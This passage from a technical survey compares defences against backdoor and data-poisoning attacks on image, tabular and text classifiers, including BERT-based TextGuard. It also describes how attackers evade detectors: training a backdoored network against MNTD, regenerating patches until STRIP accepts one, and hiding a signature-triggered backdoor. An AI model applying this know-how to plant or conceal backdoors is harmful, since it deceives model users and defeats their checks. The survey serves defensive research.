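The tests also included two datasets with numeric answers. Predictions must be within 3°C of the true temperature for Weather and within 15% of the true house price for Ames. The ensemble returns the median of its models' predictions. The median stays below an upper limit as long as most models predict a value below it, so the defender can treat each limit as a vote between two labels.

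| Dataset | Features | Median radius, FPA | Median radius, ablation | Accuracy, FPA | Accuracy, ablation | Time per prediction, FPA | Time per prediction, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 13 | 10 | 62.4% | 64.7% | 7.3 ms | 5.4 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 12 | 10 | 87.2% | 93.1% | 2.9 ms | 0.68 s |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 1 | 76.1% | 75.2% | 0.10 ms | 0.31 s |
| Ames | 352 | 3 | 1 | 65.5% | 67.2% | 0.35 ms | 0.38 s |

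The image results use the run-off. With the simple vote, FPA's median was 11 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST, where it did slightly worse than ablation. When Hammoudeh and Lowd used fewer models to match ablation's median of 10 pixels, FPA was more accurate than ablation on both datasets, with 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% on MNIST.

FPA certifies a prediction 235 to 3,134 times faster than ablation because it runs each model once, while ablation classifies up to 100,000 altered copies of the input. Training the image ensembles in the table took about ten times as long as training the ablation models.

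The MNIST median of 12 pixels is smaller than a 4×4 patch. With 80 models and the simple vote, FPA certified 25.5% of digits at a radius of 16 pixels, enough to cover such a patch in a fixed place. On CIFAR-10, 180 models certified 41.6% of photographs against changes to any 24 pixels. These certificates would hold even if an attacker changed the same 24 pixels in all 50,000 training images, a total of 1.2 million pixels.

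Defences built for patches certify more images than FPA for some patch shapes. For a 5×5 square on CIFAR-10, FPA certified 40.95% of images, while BagCert, the best patch defence tested, certified 59.95%. But the patch defences assume clean training data, and their results can depend heavily on the patch's shape. For rectangles of 24 pixels, one of them certified from 0% to 72.68% of images, depending on the rectangle's dimensions.

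### Choosing the groups

Each model has to predict accurately from very little information. With 115 models on CIFAR-10, each receives about nine pixels of an image. Also, no model can use a clue that depends on two features together if those features go to different models.

For images, the split works best when each model gets pixels spread evenly across the picture. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a model learns more from nine scattered pixels than from nine adjacent ones. Spreading the pixels evenly raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST, compared with grouping them at random. It made no consistent difference on tabular data, where neighbouring columns need not be related.

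If each feature group is a compact block of pixels, a small patch falls within a few groups and affects only a few votes. But Hammoudeh and Lowd report that blocks and bands generally perform poorly as feature groups. Overlapping groups didn't help much either. They did slightly better than random groups in many tests, but usually did worse than evenly spread pixels on CIFAR-10.

Grouping may be more useful for malware detection. An attacker who adds a writeable section to a program changes two features. If one model gets both, the defender loses one vote instead of two. The same applies when one sensor supplies several features.

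Weather and Ames represent data from many sources, such as the sensor network. On Weather, FPA certified 35.1% of predictions against changes to any seven features in every one of the more than three million training examples. FPA can use decision trees, which often work well on tabular data, whereas ablation needs models that can handle missing features. The trees do not explain all of FPA's lead, since FPA also had better medians and accuracy when restricted to linear models, which ablation used on these datasets.

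### FPA in the tests of PECAN

Zhang and colleagues, who developed PECAN, also tested FPA on poisoned data. They chose the attacks and the number of feature groups for the image tests, so the comparison is not neutral. FPA still came out ahead in one of the three tests.

| Dataset and defence | Attack success | Correct, triggered | Abstained, triggered | Correct, clean | Abstained, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
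| CIFAR10-02, FPA | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-02, PECAN | 0.87% | 22.86% | 77.27% | 69.60% | 23.95% |
| MNIST, FPA | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| MNIST, PECAN | 0.46% | 80.93% | 18.61% | 74.92% | 20.31% |
| EMBER, FPA | 0.72% | 34.28% | 65.00% | 76.41% | 23.38% |
| EMBER, PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 42.44% | 56.42% |

In the image tests, each FPA model saw only four pixels on CIFAR10-02 and 14 on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues say that models with so little information can only guess. This is plausible for CIFAR10-02, where the trigger was a single 8×8 patch. Protecting a prediction against changes to all 64 pixels requires a lead of at least 128 votes, so 192 of the 256 models would have to agree when each sees only four pixels.

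This explanation is less convincing for MNIST, because in Hammoudeh and Lowd's test, models with about 13 pixels each together classified 87.2% of digits correctly. A better explanation is that Zhang and colleagues used nine different patches at various locations. With 56 models, the radius can't exceed 28 features, and two patches that don't overlap use 32. If FPA had to cover all the patches, it would have had to abstain on every digit, however good its models were.

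The malware attack suits FPA much better. XBA changed the same three features in every poisoned program, so FPA needs a lead of only six or seven votes, whereas PECAN needs 2,400. EMBER's features also describe many separate properties of a file, and a small group of them can still provide a good deal of information about whether the file is malicious. FPA's accuracy on clean programs was almost twice PECAN's.

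The difference in attack success, 0.72% against 2.19%, is less informative because these figures seem to include programs that the defence would have mislabelled even without a trigger, and both defences apparently ran only once.

### Grouping words by what they are

Splitting a text by position would run into the moving-patch problem, because an inserted trigger word can appear anywhere. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using a hash of each word to assign it to one of m groups, so the same word goes to the same group in every text. This relies on a word having an identity apart from its position, which a pixel does not have in any comparable way.

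In one example, the trigger word is "cf" and a poisoned review reads "good and cf solid storytelling". If the words are split into three groups, the first model trains on "cf storytelling", the second on "and good" and the third on "solid", all with the review's label. Only the first model receives "cf", in training or at test time, and the other two can outvote it.

Within each group, the defender sorts the words in a fixed order, so an attacker gains nothing by rearranging the sentence. A trigger made of e different words can corrupt at most e groups. The usual vote count then gives the largest number of trigger words the prediction can withstand. With seven groups and a vote of six to one, the lead is five, so the prediction is safe against two trigger words. Even a unanimous vote of seven groups is safe against at most three.

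TextGuard covers the inserted words that F_s handles badly, because adding "sudo" to a comment changes only one of TextGuard's groups, wherever the word goes. The attacker can also repeat a trigger word any number of times or insert it in any share of the training texts.

The guarantee is weaker if the attacker also changes labels, because it only compares the prediction with that of an ensemble trained on the same wrong labels but without the trigger words. It therefore does not cover damage caused by the wrong labels alone.

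Pei and colleagues used seven groups when they measured certified accuracy on HSOL, a set of short texts labelled as toxic or normal. The attacker wants normal texts labelled as toxic, and the figures cover only normal texts.

| Poisoned training texts | No trigger word | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any share, correct labels | 82.93% | 64.17% | 40.02% | 15.30% |
| 10%, relabelled as toxic | 76.09% | 56.20% | 32.21% | 12.32% |
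| 20%, relabelled as toxic | 51.45% | 35.43% | 21.42% | 8.21% |
| 30%, relabelled as toxic | 38.97% | 22.46% | 11.84% | 3.54% |

An undefended model trained on 10% poisoned data got 0.08% of texts right with a single trigger word. The figure in the "no trigger word" column falls from 82.93% to 38.97% only because of the wrong labels. Pei and colleagues chose the relabelled texts at random, so an attacker who picked them carefully might do more damage.

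On two other datasets, TextGuard certified 36.18% of film-review snippets and 74.98% of news items with one trigger word, three groups and a 10% poisoning rate. DPA and bagging certified none at this rate, because they would have to cover hundreds or thousands of poisoned texts. All of TextGuard's models start from BERT, a pretrained language model, so the certificates don't cover poison in BERT's own training data.

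The figures for HSOL also rely on the trigger being static. The attacker has to use the same trigger words on every test text, so the same groups are corrupted each time. Pei and colleagues compute the accuracy over the whole test set for every possible choice of corrupted groups and report the lowest. For three words and seven groups, there are only 35 choices. With three trigger words, this method raised certified accuracy to 15.30%, from 10.79% when each text is certified separately.

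### Text triggers that escape

As in FPA, the count includes every distinct trigger word used across all the texts. One attack in the experiments inserts one of four nonsense words into each text, so its trigger counts as four words, more than seven groups can cover. Another attack inserts the five-word sentence "I watch this 3D movie", which would need at least 11 groups. More groups leave fewer words for each model, and HSOL texts average only 14 words.

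TextGuard's threat model also does not cover deleted words. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov overwrote parts of film reviews with "Ed Wood", they added two trigger words but also removed different words from different reviews, and those removals could affect every group. F_s, by contrast, handles replacements well and insertions badly.

Pei and colleagues report much better results against real attacks, but with a variant that has no certificate. It divides only suspicious words among the models, keeps the word order, and lets every model read the whole test text. With 10% of HSOL poisoned, this variant reduced the success rate from 99.84% to 12.08% for the nonsense words and from 100% to 10.39% for the five-word sentence. When they returned to splitting and sorting the words, the sentence succeeded 78.34% of the time.

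Even the variant did poorly against triggers without fixed words. Attacks that rewrote texts with a particular sentence structure still succeeded on 44.20% of HSOL texts and about a third of the texts in the other two datasets. Attacks that rewrote texts in a particular style succeeded on 67.87% of film reviews, compared with 77.41% without a defence. A rewrite changes many words, so clues to its style can end up in most of the groups.

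### Later work on voting over parts

*Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) applies a similar vote to graphs. It divides a test graph into subgraphs and takes a majority vote over their labels. The same backdoored classifier labels all the subgraphs, so unlike FPA, the vote does not keep poisoned training features apart.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) explains the decisions of text classifiers that vote over random subsets of the words. It identifies the words that caused a certified defence to fail, which could help a defender investigate an attack, but it doesn't extend the defence's guarantee to poisoned training data.

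DPA's certificate assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand and combines this with the vote count. When the individual models were robust, an ensemble of a few models gave stronger guarantees than an ensemble of very many. The exact calculation works only for sufficiently wide networks and covers only changed labels.

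FPA makes the same pessimistic assumption about a changed feature. If a defender could prove that some models withstand one or two changed features, FPA might need fewer models, and each could use more of the input. The gain would probably be largest for images, where each FPA model now uses only a few pixels.

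## Searching models and inputs for a trigger

Someone who downloads a trained classifier can search it for signs of a backdoor, or check each input for a trigger as it arrives. These searches work on fairly large networks, but unlike certified detection, they provide no guarantees about the attacks they miss. Each relies on an assumption about the trigger and tends to fail when an attacker violates it.

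### The smallest pattern that changes every prediction

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start with a trained network and a set of clean, correctly labelled images. For each label, they look for the smallest trigger that makes the network give that label to nearly every image. They build a triggered image x′ from a pattern Δ and a mask m, as Salem and colleagues do, except that the mask can have any value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. For a suspected label y_t, the search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

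ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over all the clean images together. The first term measures how far the network's output f(x′) is from y_t, and |m| is the sum of the mask values. The weight λ balances the two, and the program adjusts it so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

If every mask value is 0 or 1, |m| is the number of pixels the trigger covers, so it plays the same role as s. F_s allows a different change to each image, but this search looks for one mask and one pattern that work on all of them, so it assumes a small, static trigger.

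The search produces one mask size per label, and an outlier test then compares them:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its anomaly index is above 2.

Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes 12, 62, 70, 74, 78, 82, 86, 90, 95 and 104. The median is 80 and the MAD is 10, so the label with size 12 has an index of 68/14.8, or about 4.6. The label with the next smallest mask has an index of 1.2. If the attacker had planted a backdoor for every label, all ten masks might have a size of about 12, and none would stand out. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that most labels have no backdoor.

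The six backdoored networks tested each had one infected label and a static trigger covering at most 7% of the image. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions of the same networks stayed below 2. The test also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 labels in one face-recognition network. Even if these networks were typical, detecting all of only six would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%, at 95% confidence.

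The search often finds a trigger that differs from the attacker's. For a 16-pixel square on MNIST, it found a mask of size 12 in the same corner. In one face-recognition network, the attacker's square covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found a mask of size 311 in another part of the image.

### Blending an input with other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check inputs instead of networks. Their method needs only the network's output probabilities, so it can run while the network is in use:

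1. Blend the new image with each of N clean images. Most of their tests used N = 100.
2. Classify each blend and compute the entropy of the output, −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of label i. The entropy is zero when the network is certain and highest when it considers all labels equally likely.
3. Average the entropies and flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

When a clean image of an 8 is blended with a 3 or a 5, the network is usually unsure how to label it. If the 8 carries a trigger, the network still gives the attacker's label with high confidence. Gao and colleagues say they test whether the label varies between blends, but their formula measures entropy, which is how unsure the network is about each blend. Entropy would also be low if the network confidently gave every blend a different label.

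The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate. On MNIST, a rate of 1% gave a threshold of 0.026, and STRIP then missed 1.85% of the digits with a small square trigger. Allowing 3% false alarms reduced the misses to 0.75%. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each test, even with the false-alarm rate set to 0.5%.

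STRIP also separated clean images from those with a trigger covering the whole image, a faint Hello Kitty picture, but the margin was narrow. The highest entropy for an image with the trigger was 0.0024, and the lowest for a clean image was 0.0035.

STRIP assumes that the trigger overrides whatever else is in the image. Gao and colleagues broke this assumption with a backdoor designed to work on images from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The trigger worked on 98.20% of images from those classes, but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending a triggered aeroplane with a truck can presumably disable such a trigger, which raises the entropy. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against this attack unless the defender already has some triggered images to study.

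### Cutting out and repainting a region

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the suspected trigger from an image so that the image can still be classified. A driverless car, for example, can't simply discard a suspicious picture of a stop sign. Februus uses Grad-CAM to produce a heat map of the parts of the image that contributed most to the predicted label. It covers the hottest region with a grey box, and a second network, trained on unlabelled images with holes in random places, fills in the box to match its surroundings. The original classifier then labels the repainted image.

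The defender tests clean images to find the largest region that can be removed while lowering accuracy by less than 2%. In four tests with stickers, flag badges and similar triggers, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to at most 0.25%. Accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 1.7 points.

Cutting out the suspected trigger and filling the gap with a second network works when the trigger dominates the decision and covers a limited area. With a sticker over a quarter of a traffic sign, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy fell to 80.61% because the second network had to fill in so much of the image. A face-recognition trigger that worked only for certain people still succeeded 15.24% of the time, down from 97.95%. A faint pattern over the whole image leaves no region to cut out, and Doan and colleagues exclude such noise-like triggers from their threat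 model.

They also tried to defeat their own method by training networks with a penalty meant to keep the trigger out of the heat map. A weak penalty made little difference, and a strong one reduced both the networks' accuracy and the attack's success.

### Dynamic triggers against five detectors

Salem and colleagues tested their moving patches against these three defences and two others, ABS and MNTD. ABS stimulates individual neurons to see whether any one pushes many inputs towards the same label. MNTD trains classifiers on clean and backdoored networks, then uses those classifiers to score new networks.

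| Detector and measure | Static trigger | Random Backdoor | BaN | c-BaN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | not reported | missed | missed | missed |
| ABS, CIFAR-10 | not reported | missed | missed | missed |
| MNTD, average score | 67.08 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 1.47 |
| MNTD, classifiers that flagged the network | not reported | 98% | 74% | 98% |
| STRIP | not reported | not reported | not reported | entropy overlapped with clean images for some labels |
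| Februus, remaining attack success, CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 80.5% | 81.7% | 72% |

Salem and colleagues say Neural Cleanse and ABS failed because the triggers varied in pattern and location and because every label had a backdoor.

For Neural Cleanse, the second reason probably matters more. The attacker generates each patch in these attacks without looking at the image, so the patch works on almost any image. One such patch, pasted in the same place on every image, is a small static trigger, which is what Neural Cleanse looks for. But when every label has a backdoor, all the masks it finds may be small, and the outlier test has no larger masks to compare them with. This would also explain why some backdoored networks had a lower anomaly index than the clean one. Salem and colleagues did not run the detectors on networks with a single backdoored label, which would have separated the two reasons.

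Nguyen and Tran's image-specific triggers are a better test of the assumption that one static trigger works on every input. A trigger made for one image usually fails on another, so there may be no small pattern that works on all of them.

MNTD's scores fell by a factor of at least 22, but it still detected most of the networks at its default threshold. To evade it, Salem and colleagues trained a c-BaN network against their own MNTD classifier. Only one of 50 classifiers then flagged the network, and accuracy and attack success each fell by less than 1%. MNTD relies on new backdoored networks resembling its training examples, which an attacker who controls a network's training can prevent.

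Movement alone doesn't explain the STRIP result either. A patch that works on any image should also survive blending, wherever it is. Salem and colleagues made their patches easier to disturb by training with them at half strength. On MNIST, they also moved the patches from the edges to the middle, where the blended digits overlap them. Even then, they show overlapping entropies only for the labels on which the attack did best, and they give no miss rate. They also suggest a simpler approach, in which an attacker keeps generating new patches for the same image until STRIP accepts one.

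### Why two tests of Februus disagree

Doan and colleagues also moved their triggers at test time and reported that Februus removed them regardless of position. This seems to contradict the 72% to 81.7% in the table, but the settings differ in several ways.

Doan and colleagues moved a fixed pattern that the network had learned during training, whereas Salem and colleagues trained their networks on patches that varied in both pattern and place. Doan and colleagues show example images but don't give a success rate for the moved triggers before or after cleaning. The missing rates matter because Li and colleagues found that moving a static trigger by even a few pixels can make it fail much of the time. If a moved trigger no longer fools the network, a correct answer after cleaning is little evidence that the cleaning worked.

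The comparison by Salem and colleagues also has a weakness. Its 0.25% for static triggers exactly matches the CIFAR-10 figure from Doan and colleagues, so Salem and colleagues may have copied it instead of running Februus on their own static trigger and network.

It's also unclear why Februus did so badly. Salem and colleagues made Grad-CAM heat maps of their own networks, and these highlight the patches, so Februus should have been able to find them. The grey box may have left part of each patch visible. A network that has learned to react to many kinds of patches might also react to a fragment, but neither group tested this.

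Cleaning the whole image had mixed results. Salem and colleagues passed images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds them. On MNIST, this stopped c-BaN with an accuracy loss below 1%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on clean images by 4.8% and the backdoor's success by only 25%.

### Searching the network's internal features

Searching for a small mask also fails when the trigger changes an image's style. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, points out that earlier searches miss such triggers because they assume a static pattern in the input. Its method, FeatureRE, constrains the network's internal features, the numbers computed between input and output, as well as the input pattern. A filter can change every pixel differently in every photograph and still have a similar effect on those numbers.

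An experiment by Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, gives some support for searching a network's internal features. They used a CIFAR-10 network with a small white patch as its trigger and measured how the patch shifts the features on average. They then shifted the features of 100 clean images in that direction without changing any pixels. The average probability of the attacker's label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full distance. A real defender would have to search for the direction, however, and a patch trigger is an easier case than a style trigger.

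Text needs a different approach because words can't be changed by small continuous amounts. CLIBE, a 2025 detector by Zeng and colleagues, changes the weights of a text classifier. It searches for a small change that makes the classifier give a few reference texts the suspected label, then checks whether the same change also works on other texts. The change should mostly affect the texts it was fitted to if the classifier is clean, but it can affect many more if it activates a backdoor. CLIBE doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger's wording, so it can look for triggers that consist of a style or a sentence structure. However, it assumes that the backdoor makes such a change generalise unusually well.

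### Other triggers for the same backdoor

In March 2026, Abad, Franch and colleagues argued that retraining a network to ignore a known trigger can disable that trigger without removing the backdoor.

They look for a new trigger by changing an image step by step to maximise

J(x) = −ℓ(y_t, f(x)) + β·⟨φ(x), d⟩

The first term rewards the attacker's label. The second rewards images whose internal features φ(x) point in d, the direction in which the original trigger moves them, and β sets the weight of this term. The search may change every input feature, by up to 32/255 of the full range in the main tests, so the images it produces generally lie outside F_s for any small s.

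The paper then applied two repair methods to CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of trigger. After BAN, which retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, the original triggers succeeded on 9% to 21% of images and the new changes on 74% to 87%. After NAD, which retrains the network to imitate a clean one, the rates were 8% to 10% and 63% to 85% respectively. The paper's introduction mentions success above 90% after defences, higher than any of these results.

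Retraining on the new changes didn't help much either. For three of the four triggers on CIFAR-10, these changes still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

It's hard to say how much of this comes from the backdoor. The search makes a separate change for each image and uses the network's weights, so it is a form of evasion attack, and clean networks are often easy to fool this way. Abad, Franch and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean networks but don't report the same search on a clean network, with or without the repair. In the CIFAR-10 network with the white patch, a standard evasion attack that ignored the direction d also reached the attacker's label on 98.18% of images, using changes of at most 8/255.

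The paper describes its theoretical argument as a proof that alternative triggers are inevitable. The argument rests on assumptions about how the network's internal features behave, so it explains why such triggers are plausible more than it proves they must exist.

Neural Cleanse provides better evidence for the same point. The mask it found, of size 311, worked on nearly every image, although it was in a different place from the attacker's 3,481-pixel square. The clean version of that network had no label with an unusually small mask. In that network, at least, the backdoor had made a second trigger possible.

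A low success rate for the known trigger therefore doesn't prove that the repair worked. A more useful check is to search the repaired network for new triggers, then run the same search on a clean network that has gone through the same repair. If both are equally easy to fool, the remaining vulnerability is probably ordinary weakness to evasion.

### How much detection rates depend on the test

For their November 2025 review of backdoor defences, Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments. In one, they tried to identify ten poisoned networks using Neural Cleanse, BAN and a third detector, Unicorn. The detectors found successful BadNets attacks across different network designs but missed successful attacks by Narcissus, a clean-label attack. They did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on other designs, and ResNets are the networks researchers use most often to test new defences.

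A detector that finds nine out of ten backdoored networks could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, so ten networks are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

The poisoning rate also affects how well a defense appears to work. Scale-Up, a relative of STRIP, brightens an input and checks whether its label stays the same. On CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and network designs, the attack success rate with Scale-Up in place was 48.6% at 0.5% poisoning and 84.3% at 20%. Some of the increase may reflect stronger backdoors, but a paper that tests only one poisoning rate could still make the method look much better or worse.

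Changing the dataset can reverse the ranking of methods. Metasift, which picks out clean training examples, was the only method in the review that remained effective on ImageNet-1K, with attack success of 1% or less and accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy to between 9% and 13%. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, so tuning might have improved some of these results, but a defender who doesn't know the attack would have trouble tuning the methods.

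Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, and the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences.

Published tests often leave out the most informative cases. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Such an attacker reduced MNTD's detection of c-BaN from 98% to 2%. Most papers also don't discuss how the defence affects a network with no backdoor, so readers can't tell how often it would raise a false alarm or damage the network.

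## What detection can and cannot guarantee

Detectors like Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor without any warning. A certified detector is proven to raise an alarm for every attack of a stated kind. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents what it describes as the first certified backdoor detector. It inspects a network after training, which the attacker may have fully controlled. The defender needs only a small set of clean, labelled examples.

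### How CBD works

A trigger that still works after someone adds noise to the image must control a whole region around the triggered image. If the trigger is also a small change, part of that region lies close to the clean image. CBD looks for this overlap:

1. Take one clean image from each class.
2. Make 1,024 copies of each image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and record the share of copies that the network assigns to each label.
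3. Average these shares over all the images. The largest average is the network's score.
4. Train clean networks on the small clean dataset, usually 100 of them, and score them in the same way.
5. Raise an alarm if the suspect network's score is above a threshold s*, which lies near the top of the clean networks' scores.

A clean network labels most mildly noisy copies correctly, so with ten classes each label averages about 10%. A backdoored network gives the attacker's label to many noisy copies from other classes, which raises that label's average.

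Let Δ be the trigger's largest L2 size on the chosen images. Let π be its robustness, the lowest share of noisy copies of any triggered image that get the attacker's label. CBD is certain to raise an alarm if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − s*) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, as BagFlip's does. If a fraction π of the noisy triggered copies get the attacker's label, then at least a fraction Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) of the noisy clean copies get it too. The inequality is the condition for this lower bound to exceed s*.

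Suppose σ = 0.5, s* = 0.4 and π = 0.95. Then Φ⁻¹(0.6) is about 0.25 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is about −1.64, so the limit is 0.5 × 1.90, or about 0.95. A trigger of size 0.5 would give a score of at least 74%, far above the threshold.

A defender can't check the inequality directly, because they don't know the trigger. But if CBD doesn't flag the model, the defender learns that no trigger is both small enough and robust enough on the chosen images to satisfy the inequality, apart from sampling error in the shares. This holds even if the trigger varies from image to image, because the proof uses only its size and robustness.

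### Few pixels or faint pixels

The guarantee's limit of 0.95 is too low to cover the smallest pixel trigger in F_s. Turning one colour pixel from black to white changes three channels by the full range, which gives an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73. At that size, the proof shows only that the score is at least 3%, which is useless because a ten-class network's score can't fall below 10%.

A trigger that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 has an L2 norm of only about 0.87. CBD's guarantee covers this trigger if it is robust enough, but F_s includes it only if s allows every feature to change. A certificate for F_1 therefore rules out very different triggers from those ruled out when CBD raises no alarm.

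More noise raises the limit if nothing else changes. At σ = 1, the limit would be 1.90, enough for one full pixel. But stronger noise also tends to obscure a single pixel, which lowers π.

Xiang and colleagues found the same contrast in tests using small patches of random noise (2×2 pixels, or 3×3 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs), a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, and blended noise. Each cell shows the share of backdoored networks that CBD detected, then the share it was guaranteed to detect.

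| Dataset | Small patch | Faint chessboard | Blended noise | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 90% / 15% | 95% / 85% | 95% / 35% | 0% |
| SVHN | 95% / 65% | 100% / 100% | 90% / 80% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% / 25% | 100% / 100% | 60% / 40% | 25% |

The chessboard pattern changed pixel values by at most 3 of 255 levels on SVHN and CIFAR-10, so its L2 size was at most 0.65. The blended noise made up a tenth of each image, and its L2 size could reach 5.5. A pattern that looks faint can therefore be too large for the guarantee.

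### How often the guarantee applied

For their main test of the guarantee, Xiang and colleagues made 50 backdoored networks per dataset. Each had its own random trigger pattern with an L2 size of at most 0.75. They kept only attacks that worked on at least 90% of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2%. They then repeated the test with triggers of size 0.75 to 1.5.

| Dataset | Detected, up to 0.75 | Guaranteed, up to 0.75 | False alarms, up to 0.75 | Detected, 0.75–1.5 | Guaranteed, 0.75–1.5 |
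|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 100% | 98% | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| SVHN | 100% | 84% | 0% | 100% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% | 84% | 28% |

These are the best results across all tested settings, so a defender who must choose settings in advance would probably do somewhat worse. For the smaller triggers, the best guaranteed rates on the first three datasets came from treating the top 20% of the clean networks' scores as outliers. With 100 clean networks, this lowers the threshold from the 95th-lowest score to the 76th-lowest.

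A lower threshold catches more backdoors but weakens the guarantee about false alarms. If ordinary clean networks tend to score no higher than the defender's own, the theorem limits the expected false-alarm rate to about 6% when no outliers are removed. Removing 20 outliers, which lowers the threshold, raises this limit to about 25%, the rate CBD reached on CIFAR-10 in the patch tests. With no outliers removed, CBD raised no false alarms in those tests, but it detected only 50% of the patch backdoors and guaranteed detection of 5%.

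Xiang and colleagues exclude attacks with several triggers or several target labels. The inequality would still apply to each trigger separately, but the same noisy copies of each clean image would be divided among the triggers' target labels. If every label has a backdoor, as in the dynamic attacks of Salem and colleagues, no single label may dominate.

CBD can't detect WaNet's warping, which noise easily disrupts. Xiang and colleagues found that a majority vote over noisy copies of each input quickly reduced WaNet's success rate while barely lowering clean accuracy. They hope that certified detection of strong attacks and certified training against weak ones may eventually cover every attack. Neither would stop a bright patch planted by a malicious trainer, because the patch's L2 size is too large for CBD and the defender doesn't control training.

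### When a trigger looks like an ordinary feature

CBD's guarantee depends on an assumption about the trigger's size and robustness. Khaddaj and colleagues use two examples to show that, without some assumption, a defence can't distinguish a planted trigger from a feature already in the data.

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" reports an experiment in which computer-generated hats were added to some of the cats in ImageNet and the labels were left correct. Networks trained on these images were more likely to predict "cat" when someone added a hat to another animal or object. A dataset could plausibly contain some cats in hats, so a defender may not be able to tell from the data alone that these were planted.

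An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the image "tennis ball". A detection method that flags every pattern with this effect would also flag features that the network learned from clean data.

Khaddaj and colleagues point out that several defences rely on assumptions that an attacker can violate. For example, attackers have designed poison that doesn't produce the unusual activations that activation clustering is meant to detect. Deep partition aggregation assumes that features shared by many training examples are enough for good accuracy. Real datasets also contain useful features that appear in only a few examples, which helps explain why the method's certificates cover so little poison.

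Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To measure a feature's strength, they train networks on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average margin by which these networks favour the given label on examples with the feature, when k of the training examples contain it. The strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is strong if one extra example of it makes a large difference. For the detection guarantee to hold, the trigger must be stronger, by some minimum amount, than any other feature that appears in equally many examples. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first. But an attacker only needs a trigger that works, and a weaker one may be enough.

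Under this assumption, the poisoned examples can provably be identified, provided that a linear formula can predict a network's output from which examples were in its training set. If the trigger's lead is large compared with the formula's error, the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. Among all sets of the same size as the poisoned set, it is the one whose members most help the network fit each other, compared with how much the remaining examples help the network fit them.

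Finding that set exactly is too slow, and the defender doesn't know its size. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore used an approximate search, which the proof doesn't cover. They tested it on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks for each. After they removed the most suspicious 10% of examples (20% in one case) and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was between 83% and 85% in every test, compared with as low as 10.67% before. An older method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better on six of the attacks but clearly worse on one of the other two (71.27% against 84.66%).

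The assumption failed in one test, where 5% of the data was poisoned. Half of the training set already contained so many triggered images that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed it using their knowledge of which images were poisoned, and a real defender wouldn't have that knowledge.

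### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A malicious trainer can use cryptography to hide a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train its loan classifier. The company could sell applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the requested amount.

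Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The attacker treats n bits of the input as a possible signature, another bit as the desired answer, and the rest as the message. The backdoored model runs the original classifier alongside a signature check. If the signature is valid for the message and the desired answer, the model gives that answer. Otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer.

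The security proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Under that assumption, no efficient test without the secret key can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with access to the weights. Someone reading the weights might still notice the signature check, because this construction does not hide it.

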